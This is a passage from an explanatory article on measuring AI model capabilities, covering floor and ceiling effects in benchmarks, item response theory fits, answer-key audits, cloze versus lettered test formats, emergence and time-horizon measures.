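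Ceilings could also have shrunk the measured gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 by limiting GPT-4's scores. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, and GPT-4o mini and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder both scored 91%, although the three models' index values range from 119.8 to 126.1. When GPT-3 scores near a benchmark's floor and GPT-4 scores near its ceiling, the benchmark shows that the gap is large but can't measure its size.

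### A straight line fits as well as the S-curve

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler formula, in which a model's score stays at 0% up to a certain capability, then rises in a straight line to 100% and stays there. This clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. Two other measures of fit, which penalise extra parameters, slightly favoured the S-curve.

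The data can't separate a clipped line from an S-curve because a well-chosen line is never more than about 6 percentage points from the curve, which is less than the fit's typical error. This is not in itself a floor effect. The choice between the two is harmless for strong and middling scores, but it almost entirely determines the result for weak ones, as the table shows for the line closest to an S-curve with a slope of 1.

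| Rise in score | Gain in capability, S-curve | Gain in capability, clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 46% to 54% | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 2% to 10% | 1.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.31 | 0.05 |

If a model's success rate rises from one in a thousand to ten in a thousand, the S-curve implies a huge gain in capability, while the clipped line implies almost none. The overall fit gives no good reason to prefer either answer, because both formulas predict scores close to zero before and after the change.

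### Four skills instead of one

A single score per model also hides differences between skills. A September 2026 version of the index, built outside Epoch AI, estimates four skills: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on the same scales. People tend to do very well on abstract puzzles and poorly on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single ranking can't describe both.

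It also handles chance differently, starting each benchmark's curve at a fixed guessing floor, such as 25% for four options, instead of correcting scores before the fit. A score slightly below chance can then be used as it is, rather than replaced by 0.1%. However, the floor is the nominal chance rate, so the method doesn't account for clues in the options or unreadable answers.

Even so, some weak models have no stable position. The data fill only 6% of the grid of test takers and benchmarks, with about six scores per test taker. The fit needed extra assumptions to produce consistent skill estimates, such as that a new release in a family is usually better than the one before. With these assumptions, six of ten runs reached one solution and four reached another that explained the scores equally well. The two solutions differed on 18 AI models, all on the skill of long tasks. In the second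 solution, nine small models from 2023 and 2024 had lower estimates, and nine older models from 2022 and 2023 had higher ones.

Guessing is an unlikely cause, because that skill is measured mostly by tasks that require the model to do a piece of work, where a blind guess earns nothing. It is more likely that the models scored near zero on those tasks or never attempted them. A guessing floor would fix neither problem. The leading models held the same positions in both solutions.

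This version has no ceilings, and its developers suggest adding them so that the fit stops mistaking saturated benchmarks for extremely hard ones. Data are also missing at the other end, for strong models on older question-answering tests. The benchmarks that best define that skill were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. Nobody has run today's leading models on them, so those models' positions on that skill come from the fit's assumptions.

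### When the highest possible score is below 100%

A benchmark can have a ceiling because strong models answer everything correctly, but often the cause is wrong official answers, which would keep even a perfect test taker below 100%. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, and 40% for the harder Tier 4. If a correct solution to a faulty problem never earns a point, nobody should score above 57% on Tiers 1 to 3.

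Epoch AI now divides each score by the highest possible score, so 57% counts as 100%. It also uses the corrected second version when a model has taken both. The table shows the results that a curve running to 100% would give for the uncorrected scores.

| Reported score | Share of sound problems solved | Logit of reported score | Logit of corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | −3.89 | −3.31 |
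| 27% | 47% | −0.99 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 88% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 55% | 96% | 0.20 | 3.31 |

GPT-5 scored 27% in Epoch AI's early data. Among the weakest models, the faulty problems lower every logit by about 0.6, so the distances between models stay roughly right. Near the top, the measured distances are much too small. A rise from 50% to 55% looks like a gain of 0.2 logits when it is really 1.3. Steady progress therefore seems to stop if the ceiling isn't corrected for. Uncorrected guessing makes it seem to speed up instead.

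A ceiling can still distort the index scores of weak models, because an index fits one slope to each benchmark. If faulty problems limit only the best models and make them bunch at 57%, a gentler curve will fit those models better, but it will also widen the index gap between weak models. The difference between 2% and 10% is 1.7 logits, which is 17 index points with a slope of 0.10 and 21 with a slope of 0.08.

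### The four-parameter model and an audit of answer keys

Item response theory has a standard way to include a ceiling. The four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, adds an upper limit d to the three-parameter curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

With c at 0.25 and d at 0.9, the chance of a correct answer ranges from 25% for the weakest test takers to 90% for the best. Barton and Lord meant d to account for careless mistakes by able people, but in AI benchmarks a low d is more interesting as a sign that the item is flawed.

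Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the model to look for wrong answer keys. They gave 114 AI models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of these, the task is to pick the best of several responses to a user. The other three are multiple-choice versions of GPQA Diamond, MATH and GSM8K. They first dropped about 1,800 items, mainly ones on which every generative model agreed, and then estimated the models' abilities from items that stronger models tended to get right, with c fixed at chance and d at 100%. They then held the abilities constant and fitted a separate curve to each remaining item.

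The estimated ceilings were too crude to rank suspect items, because most were almost exactly 0 or 1. So Land and Bikel fitted every item twice more, with the ceiling d fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and compared the fits. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to choose the official answer. That happened for 874 items, or 4.6%. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding debatable ones, 95% had a wrong key.

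One flagged item asked about business etiquette in Japan. The official best answer included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Other errors had passed unnoticed into newer benchmarks from older data sets such as GSM8K.

The precision figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model, GPT-5.4, determined which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. The method flags items on which strong models reject the official answer, so if those models share a misconception, both the method and the check will treat a correct key as wrong. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand, which reduces this risk. For GPQA Diamond, they didn't trust AI judges to overrule the experts and counted every key as correct.

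The audit is also relevant to a test's floor. A low ceiling can mean that the answer key is wrong, that the question is ambiguous, or that the item is too hard for every model so far. When all models fail an item, their answers alone can't show which explanation is right. A benchmark with many zero scores may therefore be partly broken, and an expert would need to check the items to find out, because fitting a better curve wouldn't reveal the fault.

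A score above the ceiling that correct answers can reach is suspicious, because the model must have matched some wrong keys. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to judge responses, agreed with the keys that the audit identified as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think it likely that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. Under an ordinary curve, this agreement would count as ability.

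The four-parameter model is hard to apply to an index like Epoch AI's because it needs each AI model's answer to each item. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because item-level results are not available for many benchmarks. Epoch AI's rescaling serves the same purpose as the four-parameter model and uses one number per benchmark, but it works only where someone has already counted the benchmark's errors.

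### Are equal steps on the index really equal?

All of these corrections assume that the scale itself is sound, which some critics doubt. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on the ECI come from the assumed curve. Under the standard S-curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit and going from 50% to 88% is two, but nothing in the scores requires this spacing. The essay compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the scale's designers defined it that way.

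The critic concedes that using a different reasonable curve would not change the broad picture. Index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so most of what the charts show would hold even if the distances were meaningless. The more serious objection is that benchmark makers aim each new test at the models of the time. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, scores could climb as fast as before. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

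Epoch AI says the index's scale is linear, and that in theory a 10-point jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It attaches no meaning to absolute values, but it interprets a change in the trend's slope as faster or slower progress. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

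The clipped-line result supports the critic, since two formulas that give very different distances between models fit equally well. It also suggests that the objection matters less in the middle of a benchmark's range, where the formulas roughly agree. A comparison between two models that both have several scores there should hold up under either formula. Long distances that span many benchmarks are also fairly reliable if the curves are wrong in different ways, because some of the errors will cancel.

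Errors near the floor don't cancel out as easily across benchmarks, because uncorrected guessing makes weak models look better on every multiple-choice test at once, and a zero is uninformative on any benchmark. A claim that progress doubled in speed between two groups of strong, well-tested models is therefore more reliable than the same claim about a period that starts with GPT-2 or GPT-3.

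## How can weak models be measured off the floor?

Statistical analysis cannot recover differences that a test did not register, so testers need different data to compare models at the floor. They can present the same items in another format, record the probability a model assigns to the right answer, or choose easier items.

### One item in two formats

Lee and colleagues use an item about a man who puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever down. The model has to choose what he does next from four continuations, and in the right one he takes out the toasted bread. In the lettered format, the prompt contains the story and all four continuations, marked A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the story. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to each continuation as the next piece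 of text, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

The lettered format requires a model to compare the options and match its choice to a letter. A small model may have learned that toasters make toast but still be unable to answer in this format. The cloze format requires only text prediction, which developers train language models to do from the start.

Cloze scores usually need a correction for length. The log-probability of a continuation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token makes it less probable. Suppose a small model gives these values:

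| Continuation | Log-probability | Characters | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes out the toasted bread | −13.5 | 27 | −0.50 |
| starts driving | −9.8 | 14 | −0.70 |
| opens a textbook | −12.8 | 16 | −0.80 |
| waters the garden | −15.3 | 17 | −0.90 |

Without a correction, the model's answer is "starts driving", mainly because it is short. Dividing each continuation's log-probability by its number of characters gives the right answer the highest score. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the model gives to the same words without the story, so the score measures only how much more likely the story makes the continuation.

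### What accuracy leaves out

Let s be the score of a continuation, either its log-probability or a corrected version. There are three common ways to turn these scores into a result for the item:

- accuracy, which is 1 if the right answer has the highest s and 0 otherwise
- the probability among the options, which is exp(s) for the right answer divided by the sum of exp(s) over all options
- the outright probability, which is exp(s) for the right answer alone

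If s is the plain log-probability, the second and third are true probabilities. For the toaster item, they are 2.3% and about one in 730,000.

Both can rise while accuracy stays at chance. Suppose a model takes a long test with four options per item. At first it has learned nothing that helps it answer, so the option it gives the highest probability is correct on a quarter of the items. The table shows four stages of its training. The model gives the four answer texts a combined probability of 0.1% in the first stage and 1% in the other three.

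| Stage | Right answer's share of the options where it is the early favourite | Right answer's share on the other items (leading wrong answer's share) | Accuracy | Average probability among the options | Average outright probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% (40%) | 25% | 25% | 0.025% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% (40%) | 25% | 25% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 55% | 30% (36%) | 25% | 36% | 0.36% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% (30%) | 100% | 41% | 0.41% |

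Between stages 2 and 3 the model learns a good deal, but accuracy doesn't change because no right answer overtakes a wrong one. A smaller change then takes accuracy from 25% to 100%. On a real test, right answers overtake wrong ones at different times, so accuracy rises more gradually.

Between the first two stages, the outright probability rises tenfold only because the model gets better at predicting this kind of text; the model still knows no more about which answer is right. The probability among the options doesn't have this problem, but a model without knowledge still gets 25% on it.

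### Training curves in both formats

Small models can need a very large amount of training to score above chance on a lettered test. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), SmolLM2 began to beat 25% on lettered MMLU only after training on 6 trillion tokens. Gamayun's developers had a budget of 2.6 trillion tokens, so they taught their model the format afterwards with generated practice questions.

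In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tracked two training runs of small models at the carmaker Xpeng by testing them at intervals on MMLU and two collections of Chinese exam questions. In the cloze format, the two runs' score curves were smooth and clearly separate. In the lettered format, they fluctuated near 25% and kept crossing, so a developer who saw only those scores could not have told which run was going better.

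The finished IronLLM has 654 million parameters and scores 55.7% on lettered MMLU, so the lettered format becomes usable even for a model of this size. Yang and colleagues use cloze scores early in training and lettered scores for the final results. The clear gap between the cloze curves gives the developer some evidence for choosing between runs, but it doesn't prove that the leading run would also have led on the final lettered test.

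Changing the format doesn't make every test useful for weak models. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) tried 197 benchmarks in nine languages on models with 1.46 billion parameters and kept only 84. They wanted scores that rose during training, got above chance early, had little noise and ranked the models consistently.

### The Oslo study

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oslo applied these criteria to the test set-up. They compared ways of running and scoring 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Their 26 models had the same design, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of one language. The models differed only in their training text, which came either from the web or from machine translation of English.

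The researchers tested 11 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved during training, and judged every set-up by three criteria:

- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score, averaged over the models.
- Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and the chance score, divided by the noise. The noise is the typical variation of a model's score over its last five checkpoints.
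- Ranking consistency is how well the order of the models at one checkpoint agrees with the order at the next, in the second half of training.

They measured agreement between orders with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It runs from −1 to 1.

They compared set-ups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option won. The table gives average win rates over the three criteria and includes a later check on three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

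| Option | Win rate, 2-billion-parameter models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Outright probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |

For the small models, prompts with five solved examples also beat prompts with none in 70% of comparisons, and dividing each answer's score by its number of characters worked slightly better than the other ways of adjusting for length. Using several prompts worked better than using one. Taking each model's best prompt increased non-randomness, but partly through chance, just as the best of several guessers tends to score above 25%. At the first checkpoint, after only 2 billion tokens of training, the best prompt was already 3.0 points more accurate than the average one.

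Qian and colleagues also compared four ways of putting tasks on a common footing before averaging them. If y is a model's score on a task, these are:

| Method | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | y corrected for chance, with negative results set to 0 |
| Z-score | (y − mean) / standard deviation |
| Min-max | (y − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| None | y |

Z-scores use the mean and standard deviation across all models and checkpoints on a task, and min-max rescaling uses the minimum and maximum. No method was clearly best overall. With outright probability, the choice made almost no difference. With accuracy, the baseline method and no rescaling did clearly better than z-scores and min-max. A likely reason is that z-scores and min-max stretch every task to a similar spread. If all the models guess on a task, they differ only by luck, and stretching gives those differences as much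 weight as real differences on other tasks.

The study ranked six Norwegian models on the same tests under two set-ups, and the second ranking largely reversed the first. The first set-up used the cloze format, accuracy, no length correction, baseline rescaling and an average over categories of tasks. The second used the lettered format, outright probability, scores per character, z-scores and an average over single tasks. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web corpus came first under one set-up and last under the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

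A developer could therefore have picked opposite training data depending on the set-up. But the set-ups differ in five ways, so the reversal doesn't show the effect of the format alone. The first set-up also uses accuracy and the second uses the lettered format, both of which did badly in the wider comparison, so two good set-ups might agree much better.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up can satisfy all three criteria and still measure something narrow. Outright probability rises as a model becomes more fluent in Norwegian, and fluency improves steadily with training. Some of outright probability's 93% win rate may therefore come from how reliably it measures fluency.

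### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same question about metrics caused a long argument over how abilities appear. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for tasks with a few examples in the prompt, this meant performance stayed random up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against size for families of models such as GPT-3 and PaLM and found step-like curves. They listed 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). If abilities really arrive without warning, we can't predict what a larger model will do from tests on small ones.

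Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11% and then 60%. Counting only perfect answers makes the model seem to improve suddenly, although it improved throughout. They also blamed small tests, which can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. Their 2024 work extended the argument to multiple-choice tests, where the probability a model assigns to the correct choice often improves more predictably than accuracy.

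Later work mostly supports the view that underlying progress is smooth. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used probabilities from 6,612 checkpoints on ten benchmarks and found that estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to fit S-curves to the best accuracy attainable with a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models described later ones with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the best attainable accuracy for the same compute kept rising. Because this method assumes a smooth curve, only its successful predictions count as evidence that progress is smooth.

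Wei and colleagues were still right that accuracy jumps on some tasks, and a user who needs a correct ten-digit number has little use for a model that gets eight digits right. For measuring weak models, it is more useful to know that a model can improve steadily while its score stays at the floor, and that probabilities can show this improvement.

### Easier items, chosen one at a time

Using easier items avoids changing the format or metric, but it is hard to know which items suit a model before testing it. Adaptive tests solve this by choosing each item based on the model's answers so far.

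Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built such a test for language models. They first fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Every new model starts with the same item. After that, the program works like Li and colleagues' adaptive test, except that it always picks the most informative item left. Among items with a discrimination of 1, one that matches the model's ability gives 14 times as much information as one that is 4 logits too hard.

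They tried this on six models during training, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. The table compares the method with picking items at random. Rank distance measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill. Variation measures how much the training curve jumps from one checkpoint to the next. Lower is better for both. The last measure is the rank correlation between training progress and score.

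| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with training | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

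On MMLU, the adaptive test ranked models better and varied less than a random selection of fifty times as many items. Estimating ability instead of accuracy accounted for most of the improvement in rank distance, while choosing items adaptively made the curves steadier. The test gave barely trained models very easy items and moved to harder ones as training went on. In one run, where it stopped once the estimate was precise enough, it used about 20 HellaSwag items at the start of training and more than 80 midway.

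Hofmann and colleagues' formula has no guessing parameter, although most of their benchmarks are multiple-choice. Adaptive selection reduces the error this causes. On four-option items, a guesser's estimated ability is about 1.1 logits below the difficulty of the items it receives, so a fixed test with a difficulty of 3 gives an estimate of 1.9. An adaptive test gives the guesser easier items as it keeps failing. If the easiest items have a difficulty of −3, the estimate ends up near −4.1, which is much more accurate for a model that knows nothing.

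The method can't supply easy items that a benchmark lacks, so it would help little on GPQA Diamond, whose makers selected hard questions. It also depends on which models were used to estimate item difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. Items that all of the models solved likewise can't be ranked by difficulty, so calibrating a test for weak models requires results from weak models.

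### Tasks that take a few seconds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had to write its own easy tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

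P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln h − ln t)))

This is the S-curve of item response theory, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. Here, though, difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the models' own results, so weak models' scores can't distort it.

Most of METR's tasks take a person between a minute and many hours, and they are far too hard for the oldest language models. A model with a slope of 1 and a horizon of 2 seconds would succeed on 3% of one-minute tasks and 0.06% of one-hour tasks. METR therefore added 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick which of four files is a shell script (a small program that runs commands), and the file names make the answer easy to find.

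Using the short tasks, METR measured a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested davinci-002, which OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, and measured a horizon of 9 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since revised the measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists current estimates under version 1.1.

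GPT-2's exact time horizon is uncertain. The shell-script task has four options, so a model that scored 50% on tasks of this kind would know the answer to only a third of them and guess the rest. This uncertainty has only a modest effect on the trend. The horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in a little over six years, which is 11.7 doublings, or one every 193 days. If GPT-2's true horizon were half a second, the doubling time would be 165 days, and if it were three seconds, 203 days.

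A more serious worry is that the short tasks may measure a different ability from the longer ones. The short tasks have a single step, while the longer ones require a model to plan and correct its mistakes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, success rates jump between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. Weak models' positions depend almost entirely on the short tasks, and strong models' positions on the longer ones. As a check, the researchers left out the short tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025. The horizon grew about 20% faster than in the full trend since 2019, so the two kinds of task give broadly similar answers.

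### Probabilities in an item response model

Ordinary item response models accept only right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, also let them use the probability of the right answer among the options. If q is that probability and P is the two-parameter curve's prediction, the fit maximises the sum of

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

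A right answer has q = 1 and a wrong one has q = 0, which gives the usual formula. A probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a right answer and 0.7 of a wrong one. The method can therefore combine models that report probabilities with models that only give answers.

Probabilities help because they are less noisy than right and wrong answers. The score for a blind guess on a four-option item has a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. If the probabilities of a model without knowledge varied by only 10 points from item to item, a tester would need about one nineteenth as many items for the same precision. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right and wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right and wrong answers. Adding noisy answers to precise probabilities could make the estimates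 worse, because the method gives both the same weight.

However, using probabilities doesn't remove the guessing floor. A model with no relevant knowledge gives the right option a probability of about 25%, but the two-parameter curve falls to zero, so the analyst still has to add a guessing parameter or correct for chance.

Takayama and Shimizu's application to MMLU shows that floor effects can remain even with data from thousands of models. They used probabilities for 6,487 models from the first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard, and right and wrong answers for 79 models from HELM, a collection of test results from Stanford. Only 5 of 193 items in high school politics had a discrimination of zero, compared with 121 of 270 in high school mathematics. On nearly half the mathematics items, then, a more able model was no more likely to favour the right answer. The most likely reason is that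 most of the models were guessing.

HELM and the leaderboard had 22 models in common. Ability estimates for these models were higher when based on HELM's right and wrong answers than when based on the leaderboard's probabilities. Most of the gap seems to come from the metric. A model that assigns the right option a probability of 60% on every item has an accuracy of 100% but an average probability of 60%, while a blind guesser gets 25% on both. Because the gap between the metrics varies by model, subtracting a constant won't remove it. When the researchers converted the leaderboard's probabilities into answers by taking the most probable option, the accuracies came much closer to HELM's.

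Probabilities are unavailable for many strong models. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for its answer at the start. Probabilities are easiest to get for small open models, where they are also most useful.

### Does a change of format break the scale?

Weak models could be scored on cloze probabilities and strong ones on lettered accuracy, but the two formats may measure different things. A model's position would then depend partly on which test it took.

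Across Lee and colleagues' 22 models, the lettered format gave much higher scores than the cloze format on MMLU and much lower ones on HellaSwag. After correction for chance, switching from lettered to cloze lowers the average score by 1.4 logits on MMLU and raises it by 2.4 logits on HellaSwag. Both changes are large enough to obscure real differences between models.

Whether a model scores higher with the cloze format or when it sees all the options depends on the kind of question. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the natural continuation of a text, which suits the cloze format. Many science and exam questions ask which of the following is true, or include "none of the above" as an option, and these make little sense unless the model sees all the options. Including up to ten solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps between the formats but didn't close them.

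The best format also changes with model size. The lettered format won 33% of comparisons on ranking consistency in Qian and colleagues' small models and 71% in their larger ones. Accuracy also overtook outright probability on monotonicity in the larger models. Qian and colleagues treat these changes as suggestive because they had only three larger models.

One compromise is a hybrid format, which lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each, so the model can compare the options without having to name a letter. On Qian and colleagues' overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the cloze format scored 0.62 for small models, the hybrid 0.54 and the lettered format 0.36. For larger models, the scores were 0.52, 0.51 and 0.47, in the same order. The hybrid results come from Norwegian alone, but a tester who wants one format for all model sizes could reasonably start with the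 hybrid.

### Joining two formats through shared models

If a scale has to use both formats, it is safest to treat them as two separate tests, each with its own item difficulties. Some models then have to take both tests to connect them, as link items connect the tests of neighbouring school grades. These models should answer the same items with the same solved examples in both tests, so that only the format differs. HELM and the leaderboard don't meet this condition, because their prompts also differed and they may not have tested the same version of each model.

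The models tested in both formats must score above the floor and below the ceiling in each. If a model is guessing on the lettered test, we can't use its results to learn how scores in the two formats relate. Small models with very long training, such as IronLLM, and medium-sized open models are good candidates.

The number of shared models needed depends on how regular the relation between the two formats is. Suppose ability in one format is a straight-line function of ability in the other, and individual models deviate from the line by 0.5 logits. The table shows how precisely the shared models determine the line 4 logits below their average, where a very weak model might be.

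| Shared models | Standard deviation of their abilities, in logits | 95% margin of error of the line, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | ±0.9 |
| 22 | 2 | ±0.5 |
| 75 | 1 | ±0.5 |
| 75 | 2 | ±0.3 |

Doubling the spread of abilities helps about as much as using three and a half times as many models. About twenty models of very different strength could be enough for a rough link, while a hundred similar ones might not be. The models should also come from several developers. Takayama and Shimizu found that models derived from Mistral's formed a separate group, and that their estimated abilities differed from those of other models with the same average probability. Checkpoints from one training run are an easy way to widen the range, but they behave similarly, so each adds less information than an independent model would.

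Each benchmark needs its own formula for predicting lettered scores from cloze scores, because tests and tasks differ. A tester can check the formula by fitting it without the weakest models scored in both formats, then comparing its predictions for those models with their real lettered scores. If the two formats rank models very differently, no formula will link them, and the weak models need a separate scale. Even a formula that passes this check is an extrapolation for models at the lettered floor, because their lettered scores can't be used to test it.
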